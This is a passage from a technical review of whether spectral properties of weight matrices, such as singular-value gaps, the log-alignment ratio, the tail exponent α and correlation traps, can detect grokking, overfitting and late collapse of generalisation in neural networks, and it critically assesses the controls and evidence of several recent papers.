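- In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 weights reads a string of 24 brackets and reports at each position how many are still open. It trains on only 50 strings.
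- In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. It trains on 2,048 examples.

The measurements are of the query matrix W_Q, one of the matrices an attention layer uses to decide which tokens to draw information from. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* gives σ1/σ2 for three runs of each task with a weight decay of 1.0, and for three runs of each without decay:

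| Task | At grokking | End of training | End of training, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 1.09–1.19 | 1,756–3,187 | below 1.2 |
| SCAN | 1.02–1.11 | 6.3–12.4 | below 1.1 |

The ratio σ1/σ2 rose in all six runs with weight decay, all of which grokked, and in none of the six without it, none of which grokked. But the ratio had barely risen at the moment of grokking. By the random-matrix theory used earlier, σ1/σ2 averages about 1.03 for an untrained 128 × 128 matrix and about 1.02 for an untrained 256 × 256 matrix. One SCAN network had already generalised when its ratio was no higher than that of an untrained matrix. Xu's explanation in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* is that the network groks first and weight decay then widens the gap by pushing σ2 towards zero.

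The controls are also less informative than the result of six of six against none of six suggests, because they differ from the other runs in weight decay as well as in outcome. Weight decay might widen the gap even in a network that never generalises. Testing this would require runs that use the same weight decay as the other runs but fail to grok.

Modular arithmetic gave a different result. The twelve runs used a one-layer transformer and covered four operations modulo 97, with three runs of each. For these runs, the paper measures the eigenvalues of the "attention operator", a matrix derived from the attention weights. Before grokking, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, λ2 − λ3, shrank by a factor of 6.6 on average (range 4.3 to 8.4). Over the same period, the ratio λ1/λ2 rose from about 1.6 to 2.0.

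Much of this narrowing may come from the eigenvalues shrinking overall. The paper describes the operator as effectively rank two from early in training, so λ3 should be close to zero and λ2 − λ3 nearly equal to λ2. If λ2 fell by a factor of 6.6 while λ1/λ2 rose from 1.6 to 2.0, then λ1 must have fallen by a factor of about 5.3, and the leading gap λ1 − λ2 would have shrunk about fourfold. Whether the leading gap opens or closes in these runs therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference.

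Weight decay could easily produce a shrinkage of this size. If the operator is the product of the query and key matrices, as its name suggests, halving both matrices divides its eigenvalues by four. By the time Kataria's networks generalised, their norm had typically fallen to 0.42 times its value at memorisation. The same reduction in both matrices here would divide the eigenvalues by 5.7.

### Why a gap can open on one task and close on another

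Differences in scale are only part of the explanation, because a task can also determine how many equally strong directions a matrix needs. The following argument is an inference from the Fourier solution, not a result from Xu's papers.

Take a matrix W with a row for each number a from 0 to p − 1 and a column for each of d neurons. Suppose that all the neurons use a single frequency k but have different phases φ_j. The weight from number a to neuron j is then

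$$W_{aj}=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi ka}{p}-\varphi_j\right)=\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\cos\varphi_j+\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\sin\varphi_j.$$

So W is the sum of two pieces, one for the cosine and one for the sine. To find how strong they are, we need the lengths of the two lists of values. For the cosine,

$$\sum_{a=0}^{p-1}\cos^2\frac{2\pi ka}{p}=\sum_{a=0}^{p-1}\frac12\left(1+\cos\frac{4\pi ka}{p}\right)=\frac p2,$$

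because the last cosine adds up to zero over complete cycles (p is an odd prime and k is not a multiple of it). The sine list has the same length, and the two are at right angles. If the phases are spread evenly over the neurons, the lists of cos φ_j and sin φ_j are also at right angles, and each has a squared length of d/2. The two pieces are then exactly the two terms of the singular value decomposition, with

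$$\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sqrt{\frac p2}\sqrt{\frac d2}=\frac{\sqrt{pd}}{2}.$$

The leading gap is zero however well the network has learned the task. With several frequencies of different strengths, the singular values come in equal pairs, so the first nonzero gap is between σ2 and σ3.

The bracket task (Dyck), by contrast, has a single number as its answer, the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing ones, so one singular direction might be enough for some of the matrices. A matrix that uses only one direction has σ2 = 0, and its gap is as large as its weight norm allows. Weight decay would remove whatever the task does not need, which fits the huge ratios on Dyck. SCAN commands involve actions, directions and repetitions, so the ratio plausibly stays much lower there.

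For p = 97 and d = 128, with the same weight norm in both cases, the values are:

| Matrix | Singular values of W | Gap of W | Gap of \|W\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency, phases spread evenly | 55.7, 55.7, then zeros | 0 | about 47 |
| One direction | 78.8, then zeros | 78.8 | 78.8 |

The argument applies to W with its signs, not to |W|, which has a large leading gap in both cases.

Xu's data don't confirm the argument. In the modular arithmetic runs, λ1/λ2 was about 2 at grokking, while an ideal pair would have a ratio of 1. The difference may arise because the attention operator doesn't store the waves as an embedding does, or because the sine and cosine differ in strength. Xu also didn't establish what the leading direction of W_Q does in the bracket task. A direct test would be to measure σ1/σ2 of the embedding and check whether its first two singular vectors share a frequency.

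### The spectrum of parameter updates

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) also measured how the weights were changing. Xu took 20 successive updates to the attention weights of a two-layer transformer, wrote each as a list of 131,072 numbers and calculated the inner product of every pair. This gives a 20 × 20 table called a Gram matrix, which would have a single non-zero eigenvalue if all the updates pointed along one line. Xu tracked the gap between the second and third eigenvalues and took a decline to mean that the updates were concentrating on fewer directions.

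The experiment covered six operations modulo 97, with three runs per operation at each level of decay. The network can grok four of the operations but never generalises on the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, even with decay.

| Operations | Weight decay | Runs with a decline | Mean factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that grok | 1.0 | 12 of 12 | 40 |
| The same four | 0 | 0 of 12 | 1.2 |
| Two that do not grok | 1.0 | 1 of 6 | 1.5 |
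| The same two | 0 | 0 of 6 | 1.1 |

The 12 runs in the second row are imperfect controls because they differ from the first row in weight decay, which changes the update spectrum well before grokking. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports that the ratio of the two leading values early in training was 1.40 with decay and 2.58 without. The six runs in the third row are better controls because they had the same decay as the first row and still failed to generalise. Only one of them showed a decline, so decay alone does not normally produce it.

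Six runs on two tasks is a small sample, and the two papers describe the exception differently. Xu reports it at step 41,700, in an operation that never groks. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports what seem to be the same 12 grokking runs, but identifies the exception as a run without weight decay that grokked late on a² + b². If that is correct, the decline also appeared in a network that generalised without weight decay, which would strengthen the case for the measure.

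Scale is a problem here too, because the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix grow with the square of the update size. If every update became 6.3 times smaller, the gap would shrink by a factor of about 40 even if their directions stayed the same. Updates may well be smaller in networks that have solved their task than in networks that are still failing at it. Dividing the gap by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove this effect.

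In the runs that grokked, the gap in the update spectrum shrank by an average factor of 33 on Dyck and 43 on SCAN, although in one Dyck run the factor was only 4.5. The gap also shrank in the controls without weight decay, but gradually. On these tasks, the sign of grokking would therefore have to be a sudden decline, which is harder to define than a decline at any speed.

Xu then moved the weights slightly along each leading update direction and recorded which inputs were most affected. For addition, the pattern of effects across inputs peaked at a frequency of 25 or 26 for all three leading directions. The main frequency accounted for 16–40% of the variation, compared with about 2% if all frequencies were equally strong. For multiplication, the three directions shared a frequency only after Xu relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.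 For subtraction, the leading directions were no more periodic than the rest, and for a² + b², no simple set of waves fit the pattern. This check gives much better evidence of a learned rule than the size of a spectral gap, but it requires knowing roughly what the rule is.

### Adding activations to the weights

The log-alignment ratio (LAR) combines the spectrum of a matrix with the directions of its inputs. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026) applies it to the unembedding, the last matrix of a language model. This matrix turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

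For a matrix with n inputs, let p_i be the share of the squared singular values that belongs to direction i, as in the definition of spectral entropy. Let q_i be the share of the inputs' total squared length that lies along the same direction. Then

$$\text{LAR}=1+\frac12\log_n\sum_i p_i q_i.$$

The 2 × 2 matrix from the first section shows how the LAR can change with the activations while the spectrum stays the same. The matrix's squared singular values are 45 and 5, so the shares p are 0.9 and 0.1. If all the inputs point along (1, 1), the sum is 0.9 and the LAR is 0.92. If they all point along (−1, 1), the sum is 0.1 and the LAR is −0.66.

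If a matrix uses k directions equally and all its inputs lie within them, the sum is 1/k. The formula can then be turned around to estimate the number of directions in use:

$$k=n^{2(1-\text{LAR})}$$

Computing the LAR does not require the singular values, because it also equals the base-n logarithm of a ratio, the typical size of the outputs divided by the product of the typical sizes of the weights and the inputs. The network already computes these inputs and outputs during training. Rescaling the whole matrix does not change the ratio.

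Shehper and Vaswani first tested the LAR on twelve of the tasks from the original grokking paper by Power and colleagues. They ran each task five times, with half the data for training and a weight decay of 1.0. The networks grokked on eight tasks. The LAR started near 0.5, as expected for random weights, dipped and then rose. It was lower at memorisation than at grokking, and highest at the end. The final LAR was above 0.65 in networks that grokked and at or below 0.65 in the rest. With n = 128, a LAR of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions.

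This study has better controls than most of the others, since it compares networks trained on the same task with the same weight decay. Shehper and Vaswani also trained networks on modular addition with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, and two of these settings never led to grokking. However, the LAR also rose in the networks that never generalised, so a rise alone is not a sign of generalisation. Only the final LAR separated the two groups, and the dividing line of 0.65 came from the same runs.

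The estimate of k is accurate only late in training. Shehper and Vaswani compared it with the number of directions that account for 95% of the variation in the inputs to the unembedding. The typical error was 2.7 directions at the end of training for networks that grokked, 8.6 at grokking and 25 at memorisation. The estimate is therefore least reliable for memorising networks, which are the main ones it would be useful to identify.

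### Overfitting in a language model

In a second, much larger test, Shehper and Vaswani trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters each, five with the Adam optimiser and five with a newer one called Muon. Each model processed 2 billion tokens, drawn from a data set of between 200 million and 100 billion tokens. The models with small data sets were trained on the same text many times, and five of them overfitted, which here means that their loss on held-out text fell and then rose.

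In every run, the LAR rose early and then declined. It levelled off in models that had plenty of data and fell faster in those that were approaching overfitting. The table shows the decline between steps 4,000 and 5,000 and marks the models that overfitted at some point in training:

| Training data | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 0.0007 | 0.0030 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
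| 800 million | 0.0012 | 0.0041 (overfitted) |
| 400 million | 0.0031 (overfitted) | 0.0123 (overfitted) |
| 200 million | 0.0103 (overfitted) | 0.0221 (overfitted) |

Within each column, the models that overfitted have the fastest declines. But a normal decline under Muon is about as fast as an overfitting model's decline under Adam, so a warning threshold chosen for one optimiser would fail for the other. The rates are also noisy. In the next thousand steps, the Adam models with 100 billion and 800 million tokens had the same rate, 0.0022. Shehper and Vaswani got a clearer signal by subtracting each model's LAR from that of the 100-billion-token model. This difference closely followed the gap between held-out and training loss, but calculating it requires a second training run that doesn't overfit.

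The same models are a rare large-scale test of the simpler measures. The ratio σ1/σ2 of the unembedding stayed near 3 in all ten runs, whether or not the model overfitted. Stable rank stayed between about 15 and 20 and did not separate the models that overfitted from those that did not either. Effective rank separated them under Muon but only weakly under Adam.

Under Adam, the warning sign of overfitting was in the activations. The share of the squared weight norm in the leading direction grew for every data set, but the share of the inputs along that direction fell in the models that overfitted. The leading singular values of the unembedding matrix alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Those of other matrices might have, but Shehper and Vaswani compared the simpler measures only on the unembedding.

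All of this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. Nobody has yet tested whether keeping the LAR high would prevent overfitting.

### Timing, controls and reliance on data

The measures differ in when they change, in what kinds of failed networks researchers have compared them on, and in what someone needs to calculate them:

| Measure | Change relative to test accuracy | Comparison with networks that fail to generalise | Needed besides the weights |
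|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted spectral gap | narrows during the rise | none | nothing |
| Effective rank | falls during the rise, often continues long after | random labels; too little data without decay | nothing |
| σ1/σ2 of W_Q | rises after | only runs without decay | nothing |
| λ2 − λ3 of the attention operator | falls before | only runs without decay | nothing |
| Gap in the update spectrum | falls before and during | six runs with the same decay | successive copies of the weights |
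| Log-alignment ratio | rises before, during and after | four tasks and two data sizes with the same decay | training inputs |

Effective rank is the strongest candidate among the measures that need only one saved copy of the weights. The tail exponent α also needs only one copy, and the next section follows it through much longer runs. The LAR has better controls for grokking, but it needs inputs. It does not need labels, so it can miss a drop in accuracy. If the number vectors are shuffled in a modular addition network that has learned the task, as in the earlier example, the unembedding still receives the same set of inputs over all possible pairs. The LAR therefore stays the same while accuracy falls to chance.

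No measure in the table gives a reliable early warning. Xu also tested what share of the weights' movement lies along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic, but only afterwards on SCAN. Xu's preferred warning sign measures how much the result of training changes when the order of two batches is swapped, so it is not a property of the weight spectrum. It rose before generalisation in all 15 Dyck runs and all 11 SCAN runs in which Xu could date both events. Calculating it requires training data, labels and extra training steps.

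Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that we cannot in general infer from the training process alone whether or when a network will generalise, because this also depends on the test data and their correct answers. The same training run can succeed on one test set and fail on another. In practice, a spectral measure can therefore indicate generalisation only if the new examples resemble the training data in the right way.

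Amir's results also include a family of simple models whose features never change. Their test accuracy stays at zero for an arbitrarily long time and then jumps to one almost at once, yet the average squared error on the test data hardly changes during the jump. The models improve steadily, and accuracy jumps because many answers change from wrong to right at nearly the same moment. In such cases, nothing unusual happens to the weights when accuracy rises, so a good measure of them should change smoothly.

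## Very long training, loss of generalisation and correlation traps

Most grokking experiments end soon after test accuracy has risen. Hari Prakash and Charles Martin kept training, and their networks lost much of their test accuracy while still fitting the training data almost perfectly, which they call anti-grokking. This is a hard case for spectral measures because training and test accuracy look much the same before a network generalises and after it stops generalising. The tail exponent α distinguishes these two stages on handwritten digits but not on modular addition. A newer measure, the number of correlation traps, distinguishes them on both tasks. But the number is close to zero both in networks that have only memorised and in networks that generalise well, so it can't separate those two. It probably reflects a set of unusually large weights.

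### Ten million steps on a thousand digits

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit. The network's weight matrices are 784 × 200, 200 × 200 and 200 × 10. They used AdamW without weight decay for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the training images.

They also multiplied the usual starting weights by eight. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking outside algorithmic tasks depends on starting weights much larger than usual, and that studies without them report ordinary generalisation. The network is therefore artificial, and an ordinary image classifier may behave differently under long training.

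Training accuracy was close to perfect by 100,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, the follow-up from February 2026, describes this as a collapse "back to chance", although chance accuracy with ten digits is 10%.

In 2023 Varma and others reported a related effect called "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses its generalisation when it continues training on a smaller data set with weight decay. Anti-grokking occurs on the original data set and, in the main digit run, without weight decay.

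### The tail exponent in three phases

The table gives the average α and the number of correlation traps for the digit network and for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The second digit network started from smaller weights, with a multiplier of four.

| Measure | Before generalising | Generalising | After very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
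| Digits, traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits with smaller starting weights, average α | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Modular addition, average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition, traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On the digits, α falls throughout. In 2025 Prakash and Martin concluded that α alone separates all three phases, and that the measures they compared it with detect only the first two.

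Heavy-tailed self-regularisation predicts the best generalisation at α = 2, so the value of 2.9 at the best checkpoint fits the theory poorly. The reported uncertainty is only 0.2, and the run with smaller starting weights gave 2.7. In the main run, the second layer was fairly close to the prediction, at 2.3, but the first was at 3.6. Both values are in the theory's good range, so the results support that range better than the ideal value of 2.

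In February 2026, Prakash and Martin explained this by saying that the small data set delays convergence, and that correlation traps have already begun to damage the network by the time α reaches 2. This could be true, but it means that α passes through its supposed ideal value while test accuracy is falling, so stopping training at α = 2 would be too late.

It is also unclear whether α can warn of the loss of accuracy in advance. According to the 2025 paper, α's fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the loss, but in the February paper it comes just after. The February paper uses correlation traps as the primary signal and α as a secondary one.

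The modular addition results are the main reason to doubt α as a general test. α averages 2.0 when the network generalises, as the theory predicts. But it rises to 3.9 when the network stops generalising, close to the 4.1 from before generalisation, and the spread between layers is about 0.7 to 0.8. In this task, α can identify a network that generalises, but it can't distinguish a network that hasn't yet generalised from one that has stopped. On the digits, α fell when generalisation was lost.

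Four of the eight matrices in the generalising transformer also have an α below 2, which the theory treats as overfitting. Prakash and Martin accept this reading, writing that nearly all the layers are strongly overfitted in every phase, and call the generalising phase "rule-based memorization". However, the saved copy they analysed in detail answers every test pair correctly, so it is not overfitted in the usual sense. They found that many of its layers have only one or a few very large eigenvalues, as one would expect from the Fourier solution, which has two directions for each wave.

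### What the adding network lost

For modular addition, Prakash and Martin could examine the learned rule directly. They took one saved copy of the transformer from before generalisation (13% test accuracy), one from during it (100%) and one from after very long training (60%), and split each copy's embedding into waves of different frequencies. The same three waves were the strongest in all three copies. Together they made up 28% of the embedding's total strength in the first copy, 89% in the second and 12% in the third. If every frequency were equally strong, three waves would make up about 5%.

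The waves were still present in the network's answers. Prakash and Martin grouped the output scores by how far each candidate answer was from the right one, then averaged each group over all pairs of numbers. The right answer had the highest average score in all three copies, and the power of the three waves in these averages was about 57 times higher after very long training than during generalisation.

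Prakash and Martin call the loss of generalisation catastrophic forgetting, but the network still seems to compute the rule. Its wrong answers must come from other contributions to the scores, which vary from pair to pair and have grown large enough to outweigh the rule's contribution on 40% of the test pairs.

### How the trap test works

Martin and Hinrichs proposed correlation traps in 2025, before the long-training experiments. The test has five steps:

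1. Take the weight matrix W of one layer from a saved network.
2. Shuffle all its entries, so that each weight moves to a random row and column.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the shuffled matrix.
4. Fit a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to them, which gives an estimate of s, the standard deviation of the random entries.
5. Count the eigenvalues above the bulk's upper edge, after adding a margin for the random variation expected in a matrix of that size.

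Each eigenvalue counted in the last step is a correlation trap. WeightWatcher runs the whole procedure automatically.

Shuffling normally removes learned structure, as in the VGG16 layer mentioned earlier. For example, if the learned direction of strength 2 in the 500 × 48 layer is distributed over many weights, shuffling breaks it up and the largest singular value falls from 2.26 to about 1.36. This is slightly above the value for pure noise because the weights have a slightly larger spread than pure noise.

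The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because the test removes the correlations between weights by shuffling them before it looks for outliers. A shuffled matrix keeps only its shape and the values of its entries, so any trap must come from those values, not from their arrangement in the trained network.

### What can survive a shuffle

One possibility is a shifted mean, which acts like a learned direction, as it did in the matrix of absolute weights |W|. If the entries of an n × m matrix have mean μ, this direction has strength |μ|√(nm). It creates an outlier if that exceeds the threshold derived earlier, s(nm)^(1/4), so the condition is

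$$\frac{|\mu|}{s}>\frac{1}{(nm)^{1/4}}.$$

For the 784 × 200 layer, the right side is 0.050, so a mean of about 5% of the standard deviation is enough to create an outlier, although a mean that small would be almost impossible to see in a histogram of the weights. With a mean of 10%, the largest singular value would be about 51s, well above the bulk edge at 42s. In a 3,000 × 3,000 layer of a large language model, a mean of 1.8% would be enough to create an outlier.

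A shifted mean can produce only one trap per matrix, because it adds only one direction. It could explain the single trap that Prakash and Martin found in the second layer of the digit network, but not the average of 7.5 traps in the first layer.

The other possible cause is a few very large entries. A matrix whose only non-zero entry has size a has one non-zero singular value, also a. The same threshold applies, so in the 784 × 200 layer one weight larger than about 20s creates an outlier wherever it lands in the shuffle. Several such weights can create several outliers.

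The February paper proves a simpler version of this with a higher limit. The largest singular value of a matrix is at least the length of its longest column, and a column is at least as long as its largest entry. The edge of the bulk here is 42s, so any weight above that must produce an outlier.

The trained networks contain such weights. For each layer of the digit network, the table compares the largest weight after very long training, as reported in February, with the size at which a single weight would create an outlier. These threshold sizes were calculated for this report, assuming that the other weights still have the spread they had at the start of training.

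| Layer | Largest weight, ignoring sign | Size needed for an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 784 × 200 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| 200 × 200 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 200 × 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The largest weight in the first layer is far above its limit, and the largest weights in the other two layers are slightly above theirs. The remaining weights in each layer have probably spread out during training, which would raise all three limits, so only the result for the first layer is secure.

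The optimiser may explain these weights. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight can keep moving at almost full speed even when the training error is tiny. At the learning rate of 0.0005, a weight needs only about 30,000 steps in one direction to reach 14.8, and the run had ten million steps. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would test this guess.

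### Controls for the mean and the largest weights

The first two papers described traps as disturbances that cause a large shift in the mean of the weights. Prakash and Martin tested this in the December 2026 revision of their latest paper, which they also presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They took a digit network after very long training and averaged the number of outliers over 50 shuffles:

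| Change before shuffling | Outliers in all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
| Alter the largest weights by a fixed total amount | 37.6 |
| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

Subtracting the mean removed about two outliers, which is consistent with the limit of one per matrix. A shifted mean is therefore not the main cause of the outliers in this network, contrary to the earlier explanation.

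Setting the largest weights to zero removed 40% of the outliers. Prakash and Martin conclude that traps involve more than the largest weights, and that each trap combines large and smaller entries. But shuffling preserves only the entries' values, not their positions, so the remaining outliers must also come from those values, most likely from the next-largest weights. The result is evidence against a few extreme weights causing all the outliers, but it is consistent with a long tail of large weights causing them.

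Another check supports the idea of a long tail. Prakash and Martin compared the shuffled first layer with 1,000 random matrices of the same size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between its eigenvalues and the best-fitting bulk was 1.2% at step 140, 1.1% at step 66,667 and 13.5% at step 10 million. Only the last difference was too large to be chance, and after they removed the outliers and refitted the bulk, that difference was still 7.6%. The shuffled layer therefore no longer consists of a clean random bulk plus a few separate traps, so the number of traps must depend partly on where the software places the edge of the bulk.

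This check replaced an earlier, uninformative one. The first two papers cited p-values close to 1 from a standard goodness-of-fit test as evidence that there were no traps. That test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random matrix are much more evenly spaced than independent draws. In the December version, Prakash and Martin show that all 1,000 pure-noise matrices also gave p-values above 0.99.

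The new check may miss the most important network, though. In the earlier papers, test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, much later than the 66,667 steps used here for the grokking phase.

The papers also report different trap counts at the peak. For the digit network without weight decay, the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the first two layers at the best checkpoint, although its text reports none. The February paper lists zero. A larger comparison in the December version, with five checkpoints per phase and 25 shuffles of each, gives an average of 2.3 traps during grokking and 34 after very long training. The phases still differ clearly, but it is too strong to say that a network that generalises has no traps.

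### Trap counts and the size of the weights

Like the outliers discussed earlier, traps do not depend on the overall scale of a layer's weights, which is an advantage over the weighted spectral gap. Prakash and Martin also write that the weight norm "does not by itself distinguish the phases". In the digit network with smaller starting weights, it averaged 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 during it and 27.6 afterwards.

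These figures suggest otherwise for anti-grokking. Like the trap count, the norm is almost the same in the first two phases. The norm then rises by about 60% on average, but it varied a lot between checkpoints in the last phase, so it may be a less reliable sign than the trap count. Both measures change at roughly the same time, and both should rise if a few weights become very large.

The first two papers compared α with three other measures on the digit network. All three come from a 2024 study of grokking by Satvik Golechha:

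- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a small threshold. It rose throughout training, with a slight dip near the best test accuracy. The same dip appeared in a run with weight decay that kept most of its accuracy, so it did not predict a collapse.
- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's output probabilities change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. It stayed low during the collapse.
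- Absolute weight entropy is the sum of −|w| ln|w| over all weights w. Golechha suggested that a sharp fall signals generalisation, but it also fell sharply during the collapse.

Absolute weight entropy may have detected the same change as the traps. The term −|w| ln|w| is positive for weights smaller than 1 and strongly negative for large ones, so a single weight of 14.8 contributes about −40. Prakash and Martin reject the measure because it falls both when the network generalises and when it collapses. That is a fair objection to using it alone, but it does not show that the measure missed the collapse.

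A more direct alternative to correlation traps would be the largest weight in a layer divided by the standard deviation, or another simple measure of how heavy-tailed the entries are. Prakash and Martin object that any cut-off for such a measure would be arbitrary, whereas random matrix theory supplies one for traps. That is a real advantage, but comparing the measures on the same networks would show whether fitting a random bulk adds any information about generalisation.

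### Removing traps

The early papers treated traps as a sign of harmful overfitting. The latest one says that some are harmless, and it includes a way to rank them without labelled data. For each trap, Prakash and Martin replace the corresponding part of the original weight matrix with a random vector. They pass random inputs through the network before and after the change, using random tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the digit network.

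They measure the effect by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, p and q:

$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{r_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

The score is 0 if the change makes no difference and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Its average over the random inputs closely followed the change in test accuracy when individual traps were removed from a network.

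The score measures how much a trap matters, but not whether it helps or hurts. One version of the paper calls a trap harmful if replacing it "improves or hurts the test accuracy", so a trap that helps accuracy would also count as harmful. In that version, removing a trap mostly either reduced test accuracy further or had little effect. According to the December version, only a test with labelled data can show whether removal helps.

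It also reports that removing traps from a digit network whose test accuracy had fallen to 50.33% raised the accuracy to 64.46%. If this network's accuracy had peaked near 89%, the average for the run with smaller starting weights, removal recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy.

Prakash and Martin also compared removing the traps with a matched edit of the weights, followed by further training. The network without its traps ended with test accuracy 5.54 points higher than the network with the matched edit, and its training accuracy returned to 100%. After 3,000 more passes through the data, it averaged 2.2 outliers, compared with 37.8 in a network that continued training without intervention.

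These results are the best evidence that the parts of the matrix marked by traps contribute to the loss of accuracy. They don't show that removing those parts has a lasting benefit, because three thousand passes are 15,000 steps, a tiny fraction of the original run. An earlier version of the paper also reports that removed traps usually return with further training.

The digit network gives some idea of what the traps do. After very long training, it classified almost every pure-noise input as a 5, with nearly constant confidence. Replacing one first-layer trap made it predict 5 much less often on real test images. Over the same training, the first layer's leading singular vector changed from noise to a smooth ring and then to a digit-like shape.

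In February, Prakash and Martin took this as evidence that specific traps memorise specific prototypes from the training data. The December version calls the pictures descriptive and relies on the replacement experiment instead. This more cautious reading fits the test better, because a count from a shuffled matrix can't identify a training image.

### Weight decay

With a weight decay of 0.01, the digit network's test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level. The average α settled near 2. By the end, the first layer had two traps and the second had one, compared with averages of 7.5 and 1 without decay.

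This is consistent with traps causing the damage, but weight decay changes every weight, so it can't isolate their effect. At this setting, decay alone would halve a weight in about 139,000 steps, so a huge weight would shrink unless training on the data kept increasing it. Weight decay could prevent both the traps and the loss of accuracy without one causing the other.

The second layer had one trap both with and without decay, but accuracy collapsed only without decay. A trap is therefore not enough to show that a network has stopped generalising. The total number of traps, or their effect on the outputs, may be more informative.

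### A larger model

The latest paper adds an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained from scratch on artificial facts about 2,000 entities, with 200 relations and 20 facts per entity. The model has to combine pairs of facts. For example, if it learns that A's mother is B and that B's birthplace is C, it should name C as the birthplace of A's mother. The test uses combinations that were not in the training data.

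Over 1.5 million steps, the model memorised, generalised and then lost much of its test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed mostly perfect. Correlation traps appeared close to the point where test loss was lowest. If this holds elsewhere, developers could use a rising trap count to decide when to stop training, without any test data. The run was close to training without weight decay, because a decay of 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.0001 would shrink a weight by only 14% over the whole run.

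### Settings, seeds and replication

The controlled evidence comes from three settings designed to produce grokking. In each, the network first generalises and then loses accuracy. Like the study of the weighted gap, this work includes no comparison with networks that memorise and never generalise, so traps could simply be a sign of very long training.

The test is also of little use for distinguishing the memorising and generalising copies of the modular addition network described at the start, because Prakash and Martin's results suggest that neither would have traps. Effective rank or α would suit that comparison better. Prakash and Martin say that trap counts should not serve as universal scores of model quality or overfitting.

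They report that the phases occur in the same order across random seeds, although the time of the collapse varies. The evidence for this is thin. The main digit set-up lists a single seed, the tables of α refer only to "various seeds", and the December version describes stability across seeds only in words. The first layer averages 7.5 traps with a standard deviation of 5.6, so individual runs or checkpoints must differ a lot.

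No independent group appears to have replicated the result. The creator of WeightWatcher is an author of every study, as with the surveys of public models, so outside replication is especially important. The tool and data are public.

Other papers have discussed the idea without testing it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts that anti-grokking should show hysteresis, meaning that a network's spectral entropy would follow one path as training continues and a different one as weight decay is reduced, with a sudden jump. But the paper's runs stop at 50,000 steps or fewer, far too early to observe a collapse.

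*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify road crashes, counts eigenvalues as "correlation traps" if they lie more than three standard deviations above the bulk, using the standard deviation of the fitted power-law tail. This differs from the original test, so its results can't confirm those of the other studies. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) repeats the original test and treats the long-training result as evidence that conventional overfitting leaves a record in the weights. Prakash and Martin draw a narrower conclusion and do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces traps.

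### Traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Prakash and Martin also examined gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In February 2026 they reported that both models have unusually many layers with α below 2. The later paper counts correlation traps in each layer and finds many. They suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways, but describe the counts as screening evidence that does not establish harm.

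Nobody has shown that these layers make either model worse. Testing this would require removing the traps and measuring performance on real tasks, or comparing checkpoints from different stages of training, which OpenAI has not released. The models could have many layers with α below 2 because they are overfitted, or because the limit of 2 does not apply to them.

Trap counts have a similar problem, because the test becomes more sensitive to a shifted mean as layers grow. A trap in a large layer may therefore reflect a much smaller shift than one in the digit network. Subtracting each layer's mean before shuffling would rule out traps caused by a shifted mean, and it requires no training data. The remaining traps could still come from large weights that are useful to the model.

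## Experiments that change the spectrum deliberately

If a spectral measure merely accompanies generalisation, changing the measure alone should not affect test accuracy. This is already known for some measures in trained ReLU networks, where rescaling individual neurons changes the spectral gap and the stable rank without changing any output. Changing the spectrum during training might still steer a network towards a solution that generalises, but such experiments are hard to interpret because every intervention also changes something else, such as the weight norm or the average learning rate. So far, the experiments give some support to measures of how many directions a network uses. They also show that the tail exponent α is useful for tuning the training of individual layers, but they do not show that it detects memorisation.

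### Delaying the fall in spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measures entropy in a network's activations, not in its weights. It computes the covariance matrix of the second-to-last layer's outputs for 512 training examples and applies the spectral entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. It then divides by the largest possible entropy, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

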